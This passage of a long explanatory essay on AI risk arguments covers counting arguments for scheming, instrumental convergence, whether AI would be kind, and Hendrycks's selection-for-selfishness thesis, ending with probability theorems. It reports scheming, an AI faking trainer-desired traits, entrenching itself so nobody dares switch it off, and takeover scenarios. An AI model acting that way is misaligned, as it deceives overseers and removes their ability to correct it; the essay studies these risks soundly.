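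All of Klurl's calculations depend on a starting measure. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to show why the obvious choice, treating every possibility alike, isn't enough. The puzzle starts with an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. A chord is a straight line from one point on the circle to another. If someone draws a chord at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

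| How to draw a random chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Choose two random points on the circle and join them | If one point is a corner of the triangle, the other must fall on the third of the circle between the remaining corners | 1/3 |
| Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius | The point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
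| Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord | The point is inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Each method of drawing the chord treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer until we choose a method. Similarly, we could express our ignorance about a future AI system by assigning equal probabilities to its possible goals, to the possible settings of its adjustable numbers, or to the computer programs it might resemble. These choices would give different probabilities that the system ends up friendly.

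A commenter objected that there may be many reasonable ways to lay out the possibilities, but nearly all of them give a tiny share to minds that value human happiness. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied with an example about DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse. The author guessed that almost none of those creatures would have legs, because most would be blobs of brain, yet evolution produces legs quite easily.

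The commenter has a point about the circle. Bertrand's three answers are all between a quarter and a half, and if every reasonable measure put the share of friendly minds between one and two in a trillion, the choice of measure would hardly matter. But the example of the legs shows that the gap can be far larger between a measure that treats all possible designs equally and one that favors the designs an actual process tends to find. Forecasts of that process's outcomes should use the second kind of measure if possible. The author still thought that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less of it the further they are from how people train AI systems.

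### Bits of program instead of words

Klurl and Trapaucius both believe in Simplicity's Razor, their name for the rule that simpler explanations are more probable. Trapaucius judges simplicity by the length of the word, which favours korrigibility. Klurl says the starting measure should instead be the number of bits of program needed to make a mind korrigible.

We can turn this into probabilities by imagining that we choose each bit of the program by flipping a fair coin. Any particular program of *k* bits then has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves the probability. If one way of relating to parents takes 1,000 bits and another takes 1,010, the shorter starts out 1,024 times as likely. Something we can name with a short word may still need a long program, because the listener's brain already contains the program that the word refers to.

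Trapaucius replies that his own korrigibility required no coincidence, because his parent wanted it and wrote many lines of code to produce it. He argues that natural selection could want it too. Klurl answers that natural selection, unlike the parent, has no concept of korrigibility. He offers the example of foxes that eat too many rabbits and then starve. Trapaucius expects evolution to make the foxes restrain themselves, as any engineer would. He has started with the solution he likes and then looked for a reason why evolution would produce it. But a fox that eats less leaves fewer cubs than a neighbour that eats more, so restraint doesn't spread. When experimenters in the story selected whole populations for slow growth, some of the creatures kept their numbers down by eating each other's young.

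Counting bits is better than counting words, but it doesn't give us a number for korrigibility. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language with a built-in command for korrigibility, the program would be very short. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed length, which stops mattering once there is enough data to explain, but it could easily change the answer when we have little data about one unfamiliar mind. There is also no general method for computing the shortest program that produces a given behavior. And as Trapaucius notices, evolution changes whatever already works instead of trying programs in order of length. Klurl rightly replies that this doesn't particularly favor korrigibility, but it does mean that program length isn't the right measure for fleshlings.

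### If desires were drawn at random

An AI can have goals its makers didn't intend without being dangerous. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why they expect danger anyway. They think current methods could produce AI systems with a huge variety of final goals, but that many of those goals require similar means, just as drivers with different destinations all have to stop for fuel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*, and his list of shared means includes staying alive, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources.

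David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom's definition conflates two claims: that having these things would help an agent reach most goals, and that agents will probably pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives himself as a counterexample to inferring the second from the first. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

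Gallow then tests whether agents would pursue the things on Bostrom's list if their desires were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Every way the world could turn out, *W*, has a number *D*(*W*) that says how well it would satisfy her. We know nothing about these numbers except that

- we expect the same average value for every world,
- values above and below that average are equally likely, and
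- learning her value for one world tells us nothing about her value for another.

Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum over all worlds of *P*ₐ(*W*) · *D*(*W*), where *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability she gives to *W* if she does *A*.

Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as *B* to *A*, even if *A* is "acquire vast resources" and *B* is "do nothing". With three or more options, there is a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. If her values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, our uncertainty about the expected utility of *A* has a standard deviation of σ · √(Σ *P*ₐ(*W*)²). This is σ for an act with one certain result, and 0.71σ for an act with two equally likely results, because a very good result and a very bad one can partly offset each other. The certain act is therefore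 more likely to be either the best option or the worst.

The effect is modest. If Sia has two acts whose results are certain and one coin toss, and they all lead to different worlds, she picks the coin toss about 30% of the time and each certain act about 35%. If a lottery over a hundred equally likely results replaces the coin toss, she still picks the lottery about 25% of the time. This is almost exactly the minimum Gallow derives for any one of *n* acts, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

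He finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of decisions, one toward keeping her present desires and one toward acts that leave her more choices later. He finds no bias toward survival, resources, technology or self-improvement as such. He concludes that these results at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

Readers of the paper raised two good objections. One is that real agents value similar worlds similarly, which violates the assumption that Sia's values are independent. The other is that comparing acts in pairs can hide a strong tendency. Suppose one door leads to nine prizes and another leads to one, and Sia ranks the ten prizes at random. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes, but 90% of the time her favourite is behind the first door. If gaining power is like opening that door, most random desires will favour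 it.

That agrees with Gallow's own finding about keeping choices open, so the disagreement is about whether power and resources work like the door with nine prizes. In his replies, Gallow said that much depends on whether Sia commits to a complete plan at the start or decides again at each stage, and that he wasn't confident what random desires would lead to in the case his critics described. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that wanting power isn't the same as wanting to destroy everybody else. Countries seek power without wiping out every competitor, and they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

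Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random. He says it is fair to object that if we train Sia for some task, she is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things she might want.

### Counting schemers

The dispute about training has centred on *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later for its own purposes. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith described a "counting argument" for expecting this. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would serve all of them. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a weaker, "hazy" version, in which the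 possibility deserves substantial weight just because there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer. He admitted that this version was "not especially principled".

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network that learns the real pattern in its training data has to give specific answers to new questions, while one that only memorises the data (*overfitting*) can give any answers at all. By this reasoning, there are more ways to memorise than to learn the pattern, so training should nearly always produce networks that fail on new questions.

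They work this out for an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. The network saw only 992 of the 100 million possible questions, each of which has 19,999 possible answers. Of all the complete sets of answers that get those 992 questions right, only one in 19,999 also gets any particular new question right. The share that gets more than half of the new questions right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. But trained networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

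Networks that fail in this way do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding networks for doing badly on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training by gradient descent produced none of them. It produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks had similar adjustable numbers.

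Belrose and Pope trace the error in counting arguments to the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. A falling die can point in any direction, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, also criticised the prominent counting arguments in a memo inspired by a draft of their essay. He worried that people in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound arguments.

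### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the modern idea of scheming, answered that the parody counts the wrong things. It counts *functions*, which are complete lists of which answer goes with which question. He thinks we should count the programs, or *algorithms*, that could produce those answers, and that counting them predicts that networks will learn the real pattern.

His reason is that a simple function can be written in many more ways than a complicated one. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* explains this with dead code, the parts of a program that never run. Among programs exactly 20 bits long, if a behavior needs only 10 bits, the other 10 can be anything, so 1,024 programs produce it. If a behavior needs 15 bits, only 5 are free, so 32 programs produce it. Even if every program is equally likely, the simpler behavior is 32 times as likely. The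 rule for addition is short and a list of millions of arbitrary wrong answers is very long, so far more programs produce addition than produce the list.

This is a good answer to the parody, because the absurd results of counting functions aren't a reason to reject every argument from counting. But it leaves open whether to expect schemers. Defenders of the essay asked what counts as an algorithm here, and whether there is any fact about which one a network is running. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the actual settings of a network's adjustable numbers, but that nobody understands them well enough to do this effectively.

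Commenters have also argued about how such a count would come out. One, defending the case for expecting scheming, imagined a system's goal as an entry written into its program. "The goal is helpfulness" is one possible entry, but there are a great many others, such as "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus". A system that understands its situation could give the right answers in training under any of these goals, so training wouldn't remove them. The same commenter accepted that scheming takes extra work, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. This counts against scheming, though perhaps by very little in a system capable enough to be dangerous.

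Belrose and Pope doubt that a trained network stores its goal separately. They think it has a collection of habits suited to different contexts, and that "its goal" is our summary of those habits. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a frog snaps at flies but also at any other small black dot, and nothing in its evolution settled which of these it is aiming at. They don't see this as a problem, since the frog gets fed. Klurl would ask what happens to the frog when many of the black dots around it are inedible.

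Their figure of 0.1% needs more support than the parody can give. Even if every argument for scheming were worthless, that would not prove safety. Trapaucius also moved from "your argument for a bad outcome fails" to "the outcome will be good". To reach 0.1%, training would have to favour non-schemers over all schemers combined by about a thousand to one. They offer some evidence that training favours non-schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with something. But they present this very briefly and leave the details for a later essay.

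### Weighing minds by how readily training finds them

One critic of counting arguments used a biased coin to show that the number of wrong answers doesn't matter once we know how likely each one is. If the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, its chance of heads could still have infinitely many values, and nearly all of them are wrong. But we can be confident that it is between about 57% and 63%, because the tosses make values outside that range improbable.

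Klurl's formula still holds if *r* measures how much more readily training finds the target than it finds each competitor. His list of steps also applies. The starting measure comes from the network's design and random initial settings, and from the kinds of solution gradient descent reaches most easily. The filters are the training data, the later stages of training, and any tests that lead developers to reject a system. The competitors that matter are those that would behave like the target in every situation the developers checked but differently elsewhere. Training scores can't distinguish these from the target, so a developer who is confident of having hit the target needs some other reason to think training finds it more readily.

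Sometimes there is such a reason. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an AI system learned to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the system learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. This is the sort of mistake Klurl warns about. But when the coin was somewhere else in only a couple of percent of the training games, the system learned to go for the coin. Astronomically many strange rules would have fitted those games too, and training didn't produce them. The result is encouraging for goals that a developer can test with a change as simple as moving a coin, but it is weaker evidence about a system that knows it is being tested.

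Under this version of the argument, even someone who starts with a very pessimistic measure can end up with moderate probabilities. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* made an offhand estimate. They guessed that a random superintelligent network would have a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly, that training it first to predict human text would raise this to about 20%, and that further training would raise it to perhaps 50%. On these guesses, the final answer depends very little on the original count. The commenter said that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds.

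*Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that they offer no testable theory of AI preferences. That objection would not apply to a claim about how readily training produces each kind of mind, which researchers can test by training many systems in similar ways and comparing them.

A LessWrong reader thought the dialogue also failed to address the people it most needed to persuade. Trapaucius says korrigibility is the natural way for any mind to think, but people who find Anthropic's Claude models fairly corrigible needn't believe that. They can say that the models first learned from a huge amount of human writing, where following instructions is a common and recognisable pattern, and that later training selected this pattern. That would be a favourable starting measure followed by a strong filter. The reader added that the result may not have to be exact,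 since engineers used Newton's slightly wrong theory of gravity to land people on the moon.

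## The view that broad traits stay predictable, with kindness as the test case

Some people who forecast what minds will be like generally expect to get the details wrong, but also expect a few broad traits to keep appearing. Nobody who saw the first handaxes could have predicted opera or stamp collecting, but Klurl guessed that young fleshlings would feel something like love for their parents, and he was about right. Very different minds may face the same pressures, or a mind may have so many preferences that a few will probably be ones people hope for.

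Kindness is the trait people argue about most, because it may determine whether humans can live alongside something much more powerful. In this dispute, a kind mind gives some weight to what weaker creatures want, even if they can't repay or punish it.

Soares described the hopeful view in 2022 before arguing against it. On this view, a young mind grows up among others with their own desires and does better when it treats them well than when it crosses them, so it may often come to care about them for their own sake. Humans offer some support for this. If ruthlessness were an advantage, we would expect psychopaths to have taken over the species long ago. They haven't, partly because people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care. An AI that developed in a similar way might have baffling taste in art and still want to share the future with us.

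### Soares's four reasons for doubt

Soares thinks this view is wrong, mainly because other traits could have served the same purpose as kindness did for our ancestors. Kind people presumably left more descendants because others trusted them and allied with them. But a creature could also win trust without caring about anyone, either through a long record of honesty or by having a mind so easy to read that others can tell what it is planning.

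He also thinks that human kindness has many settings, such as how much we adopt another person's goals as our own, how long our patience lasts, and what we count as cheating. A mind with different settings might have something we wouldn't recognise as kindness. We have learned to watch for power corrupting people, but an AI's version of kindness might break down under some other condition that nobody would think to guard against.

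His third reason is that the same incentives can have different effects on minds that work differently. *Human Values Are Contingent* illustrates this with empathy. When we see someone drop a rock on their toe, we wince. The supplement speculates that our ancestors needed to predict one another and did it by using their own brains as models, which worked because their brains were alike. The imagined pain wasn't fully separate from their own feelings, so it hurt a little. An AI has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain from the outside. It could learn to predict exactly how much the rock hurts without being bothered by it.

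Yudkowsky and Soares think empathy is like the blood in a human arm, which a robot arm doesn't need in order to grip. Soares also gives a sillier example, in which someone who knows only horses expects every good vehicle to be edible.

Finally, a mind that examines its own values may change them. Suppose an AI feels kindness only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When the AI notices this, it could conclude that it should care about distant people too, or it could discard the kindness as a glitch. The strength of the feeling doesn't determine which it will do. Soares imagines someone who loves sneering at the other side, feels only a faint unease about it, and eventually stops because of the unease. Reflection made that person kinder, so the example supports the claim that reflection has unpredictable results, but not that it usually destroys kindness.

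The supplement extends the argument to aliens. An alien species might become good at arithmetic before it starts living in large groups. Its members could work out that one neighbour shares half their ancestry and another an eighth, and help each accordingly, without developing a general goodwill that might extend to strangers. Species that live like ants, where workers are very closely related to their queen, might not need general goodwill either. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be sad but not shocked if only about 1% of the aliens we met cared about outsiders like us. They think such care is much less likely to arise spontaneously in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text.

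These are plausible stories about where human kindness came from, but they don't show how common kindness is. Another page of the supplement, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, argues that it isn't clear a second run of primate evolution would reliably produce kindness and true friendship. That may be true, but it is as consistent with an 80% chance of kindness as with an 8% chance. To show that kindness is rare, Soares would need a reason to think evolution or training usually produces one of the alternatives.

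### Christiano asks for a trillionth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made roughly this complaint in 2023, in a long exchange with Soares. He objected to the confident claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all just to use their atoms. He still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

Christiano was asking for very little kindness. Humans eat cows, but he thought humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. As he understood Soares and Yudkowsky, they gave a 90% chance that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to this. If they were right, humans, the only intelligent species we can observe, would be at least a million times kinder than that AI, and he wanted to know what made humans so unusual.

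One objection is that we treat kindness as an important trait, and are impressed that evolution produced it, only because we happen to be kind. Christiano agrees that this would be a good objection to expecting AI to like art, since we ask about art only because we like it. But he argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI will spare it, so we would ask about kindness even if we weren't kind. This is a good reply, although it still leaves us with a sample of one species.

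Yudkowsky had also listed about ten accidents that made humans kind. For instance, our ancestors needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, and they used empathy to understand each other. He took the length of the list as a sign that other minds would be unlikely to follow the same path. But Christiano argued that if ten separate things each made one species somewhat kinder, other species probably have their own lists of such causes, and nobody has shown that ours is unusually long.

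Christiano could also write such a list for AI. Developers train these systems in settings that reward kindness to people, the systems learn by imitating human writing, and everybody expects them to appear kind. These influences might produce only the appearance of kindness, but he saw no reason to think they are weaker than those that acted on apes.

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Natural selection shaped human feelings while our ancestors were still fairly stupid. If it had kept shaping us after we could work out which kind acts didn't benefit us, we might have lost the habit of kindness. Developers do keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so it could lose its kindness this way. But this should matter only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, and Christiano doubted that it usually is. He thought the arguments against kindness might reduce its probability to 50%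 or somewhat lower, but that a probability near zero "seems like a joke".

### A thousand chances to be kind

Christiano also argued that if a mind has a messy collection of preferences, each one is another chance for some kindness to appear. He thinks selection barely acts against an amount of kindness as small as a trillionth. The argument is stronger when the preferences are less correlated.

Suppose a mind has *N* preferences, and each independently has a probability *p* of being kind. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

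1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is 0.001 and there are 1,000 preferences, the probability that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 preferences it is 99%. So the mind very likely has at least one kind preference, even though any given preference is almost certainly not kind.

Like the many-routes arguments, this depends on independence, and a shared requirement limits the total probability. Suppose that none of the preferences can be kind unless the mind has a particular feature, such as using its own brain to model other minds, and that the feature has a 10% chance of being present. Each preference still has an overall probability of 0.001 if it has a 1% chance of being kind when the feature is present.

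| Number of preferences | Chance of at least one kind preference, if all are independent | Chance if all depend on one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10% |

The average number of kind preferences is the same in both columns. But when the preferences share a cause, minds tend to have either several of them or none.

Much of the dispute is about which column describes real minds. Soares's story about empathy suggests a shared cause that AI systems probably lack, while Christiano's lists suggest several separate causes. But a shared cause can also be likely. If a system's kindness depends entirely on learning from human writing, and there is a 90% chance that such learning has the right effect, then the chance of kindness is at most 90% instead of 10%.

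If the 1,000 preferences in the example count equally, a single kind one controls a thousandth of the mind's resources, which is a billion times more than Christiano needs. With a trillion equal preferences, each would need only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind to give the same 63%. The calculation shows that kindness can be rare among preferences and still common among minds. We don't know whether this is true, because nobody knows how to count a mind's preferences, let alone measure how likely each one is to be kind.

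### Kindness as something people learn

Another reply comes from *shard theory*, the view that a person's values are a large collection of learned drives, or "shards", that become active in particular situations. Pope, Turner and colleagues developed the idea in a series of essays, *Shard Theory* (2022). *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens whatever thoughts came just before, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a drive that influences decisions involving the friend.

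On this theory, evolution produced our values only indirectly, through a learning process that forms each person's values from their experiences. Pope accepts that evolution may have arrived at this process for weird reasons that will never apply to AI. But the process exists, it makes people nice fairly consistently, and researchers can study it. He compares this to the Wright brothers, who learned about flight by studying birds and didn't have to repeat the evolution of birds to do so.

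This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses human kindness as an evolutionary fluke. An accident can produce a reliable mechanism, and engineers may be able to copy the mechanism without repeating the accident. Defenders of the theory add that the mechanism still works despite some large changes. People born blind never see smiles or other visual rewards that might teach a child to care about others, but they don't seem to care any less.

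One defender also thinks kindness could be greatly improved. The kindest of 1,000 people may be far kinder than average, and picking them out takes only about ten bits of selection, since ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 1,024 people. So deliberate engineering might achieve much more. That could be true, but selection can only find people who already exist, and the comparison doesn't show how to build kindness into something that isn't a person.

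Human kindness is also weaker evidence here because people are usually nice to others who have about as much power as they do, and an AI would need to be nice to creatures with far less. Few people are vegan, for example. When someone asked how many humans could be trusted with much weaker beings, one reader guessed between one in ten and one in a hundred million. Shard theorists reply that some people care deeply about animals, and parents love children who are completely in their power. Developers don't need every mind to turn out that way as long as they can learn what made those people different, but nobody has yet explained this in enough detail to build it.

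Soares answered shard theory by considering Turner's proposal for training an AI to make diamonds. He expected the AI to pick up drives toward glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, and being near diamonds. It would also need drives to understand the world and use its memory well, or it would never become intelligent. He saw no reason to think the AI would settle on making diamonds after reflecting on all these drives, and he thought kindness had the same problem.

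But the diamond problem is unusually demanding, because the AI must devote all its resources to a single goal. Soares distinguishes this from building an AI that makes a decent amount of diamond but also uses a lot of its resources for other things. Christiano's argument requires far less than that, only that some kindness remain.

### What the kindness would consist of

Soares conceded to Christiano that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, there would be a decent chance that people alive now would enjoy the future. But he considers this a narrow target because there are many ways to "satisfy preferences". An AI might grant everybody's wishes, and only the most careful wishers might survive. He also asks whether an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

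He also doubted that humans are kind in the relevant sense. If we met a young alien civilization, he thinks we would want to teach it the meaning of friendship more than we would want to give it what it asked for. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become creatures that understood friendship. An agent with a small preference for giving weak creatures what they want can therefore spend nothing on it, because a slightly different preference for improving them uses up all the resources.

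Christiano thought this misdescribed how ordinary people help. They ask the creature, and if it hates the help, they try something else. They can avoid killing it without a complete theory of what it would want after long reflection. Another reader added that anyone afraid of ruining the aliens could just leave them alone.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a deeper problem. He thinks that concepts like "existing creatures" and "preferences" may stop making sense when a much smarter mind examines them. Someone from an ancient society might be shocked to learn that people in the future do nothing for the gods in the sky. We stopped because we no longer believed the gods existed, not because we became crueller. An AI could likewise start out caring about people and later decide that "what humans want" was a similar confusion.

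Christiano doubted that people would give up almost all their kindness to existing creatures if they had more time to think. He pointed out that the question was now about human nature, on which AI experts have no special authority. Another participant argued that an AI with some kindness would foresee the danger and steer its own development away from results it would find horrifying. That protects kindness only if the AI can predict where its reflection will lead, which Habryka thinks is very hard.

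The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and alter them to suit itself instead of killing them, and he gave this a probability of at least one in a thousand. He and Christiano still disagreed widely, but no longer only about whether an AI would care about weaker creatures in some way. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how many of those ways would be good for us. The forecast that an AI will have some preference about humans is coarse and could easily come true, but evidence for it is weaker evidence for the more specific forecast that the AI will treat humans as they would like.

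### How far a little kindness would go

Even a trillionth of an advanced AI's resources might be a large amount. The Earth receives a little less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all the Sun's output could leave the Earth its normal sunlight by giving up less than a billionth of its energy. A trillionth would be only about 1/450 of that sunlight, which is too little to keep the planet warm and its plants growing, but roughly twenty times as much energy as people use today. Christiano said that humans might survive only in some stored form if the AI's kindness were a trillionth, but that at a billionth he didn't think they would have to die.

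However, sparing the Earth would take the largest share of an AI's resources at the beginning, when it has little else, and that is also when it would decide whether to build over us. The share would shrink if the AI later spread to many stars. One reader concluded that an AI probably wouldn't start being nice at all, and added that people would be a continuing burden because it would have to keep planning around them.

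A small preference for kindness must also compete with larger preferences about the same thing. Humans spend money on protecting animals, but they spend far more on meat, eggs and cheese. That protection has saved some wild species, but it does little for battery hens. A billionth of an AI's resources could be enough for humanity if the AI had no other use for the Earth. If it did, we would need it to care about us more than about that use.

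So Christiano's argument works best against the claim that everyone will almost certainly die. It gives much less support to the hope that people would keep control of their future, and he never claimed that it supported that hope. He thought handing the universe over to AI would probably be a mistake even if nobody died.

### The opposite forecast: selection for selfishness

Broad forecasts can also be pessimistic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to make the most influential AI systems selfish, regardless of how they work internally. Like those who hope for kindness, he predicts a broad trait from a pressure that many different minds would face.

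Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. AI systems differ from each other, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some more than others, so he concludes that natural selection will apply to AI systems too.

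He then argues that selection usually favours selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon lose out. Similarly, an AI system so entangled in a company's work that nobody dares to switch it off is more likely to still be running next year than one that is easy to switch off. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", and may earn its owner more money. Even if some developers build considerate systems, Hendrycks expects others to build less considerate ones that outcompete them. He accepts that governments and companies could prevent this, but only with a degree of coordination the world has never seen.

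By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a thing spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts. So does one that helps people develop smarter systems that are harder to understand, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument. This definition makes the forecast more likely to come true but less alarming, since even a cash machine could be selfish in this sense. The danger comes from systems that actively resist control, and predicting those requires a separate argument.

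Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as wild lions, but breeders have selected many dogs for gentleness and obedience. A dog that bites people may be put down before it can have puppies. When the conditions hold, some traits will spread, but which ones depends on who or what is doing the selecting. Developers decide which AI systems to copy, change or abandon, so Boudry and Friederich consider domestication a better comparison than life in the wild.

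Hendrycks can reply that competition leaves developers no choice, but competition doesn't always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics expected companies to neglect safety. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both. It has many more uses, so regulators have more kinds of failure to anticipate, and its makers don't understand its inner workings well. They answer that farmers bred animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although this sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

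A more serious problem with the comparison to dogs is that a sufficiently capable AI might work out which traits its trainers want and fake them, which a dog can't do. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair point against Hendrycks, but it doesn't make AI any safer, since the selfishness could come from some other part of training. Boudry and Friederich also point out that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army could want lethal AI.

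They agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection could make them selfish and dangerous. They think very advanced systems would probably avoid this by planning their own development. However, an AI with that foresight would select for whatever served its own goals, so humans would benefit only if it already cared about them.

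Feral competition would also test Christiano's claim that selection barely acts against tiny amounts of kindness. Suppose two lines of AI systems start out identical, except that one gives away a fraction *c* of its resources and so grows more slowly by that fraction each generation. After *n* generations, the kind line is (1 − *c*)ⁿ times the size of its rival. Hendrycks thinks that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. If *c* is a trillionth, the kind line is still 99.9% of its rival's size after a billion generations. If *c* is a millionth, which is less than Christiano thinks humans give, the kind line falls to 37% of its rival's size after a million generations and to practically nothing after a hundred million.

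## When many factors cancel and when they compound

The kind AI systems in that example fall behind because the same small disadvantage compounds every generation. If each generation had instead added an independent advantage, sometimes to the kind systems and sometimes to their rivals, most of these advantages would have cancelled out. Trapaucius's claim that many complications produce normal outcomes is close to a theorem when the influences are independent and add up, but it can fail badly when they share a cause, multiply, or feed back on themselves.

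### Independent influences that add up

If someone flips a fair coin 100 times, the average result is 50 heads. The number will be between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, and the chance of 75 or more is about 3 in 10 million. Results near 50 are more likely because more sequences of flips produce them, not because anything pulls the coin back toward the middle. About 400,000 times as many sequences have 50 heads as have 75. This is an example of *cancelling*, in which many independent influences offset one another and the total stays near its average.

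The *law of large numbers* makes this general. If *n* independent influences all have the same distribution, with mean μ, then for any margin δ, however small,

P(|their average − μ| > δ) → 0 as *n* grows.

The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from the mean. If each influence has standard deviation σ, the average of *n* of them has standard deviation σ/√*n*, so halving the spread takes four times as many influences.

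| Fair flips | Standard deviation of the number of heads | Standard deviation of the share of heads | Chance of exactly half heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 percentage points | 8% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 points | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05 points | 0.08% |

Adding flips makes the coarse forecast "about half" safer and the fine forecast "exactly half" worse. Trapaucius and Klurl could both quote this table.

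The *central limit theorem* also gives the shape of the spread. If *S* is the sum of the *n* influences, then as *n* grows, the distribution of

(*S* − *n*μ) / (σ√*n*)

approaches the standard bell curve, which has about 68% of results within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. The influences themselves can be lopsided or take only two values, and the sum will still be bell-shaped. The mathematician Tao (2012), in *E pluribus unum*, discusses this kind of *universality*, in which very different small-scale rules lead to the same large-scale law. He adds that researchers observe it widely but can't yet prove it rigorously in every case.

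These theorems support Trapaucius less than he wants, because they don't determine the value of μ. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time will reliably give about 90 heads in 100 flips. If thousands of small independent causes added up to a fleshling's attitude to visitors, most fleshlings would be close to the fleshling average, but that average could be far from what a machine considers normal.

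The central limit theorem also requires the influences to be independent, or nearly so, and, if they don't all have the same distribution, it requires that no single one dominate. *Lindeberg's condition* makes the second requirement precise. If *s*² is the variance of the sum (the square of its standard deviation), then for any fraction ε, the share of *s*² that comes from individual influences falling more than ε*s* from their own means must shrink to zero as the number of influences grows. If a gambler bets £1 on each of 100 coin flips and £1,000 on one more, the small bets will mostly cancel, leaving a gain or loss of around £10, but the gambler will finish about £1,000 up or down because of the large bet.

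The influences must also have a finite variance. If you stand one metre from an endless straight wall and point a torch at it in random directions, most spots of light will land nearby, but a spot can be miles away when the torch is almost parallel to the wall. About 6% of spots land more than ten metres from the point on the wall closest to you. The average position of a thousand spots has the same 6% chance of being that far away, because one enormous value can outweigh all the others. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, blame introductory courses for leaving this out. A more general version of the central limit theorem allows sums to settle into either a bell curve or a distribution in which extreme values are much more common.

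### Influences with a shared cause

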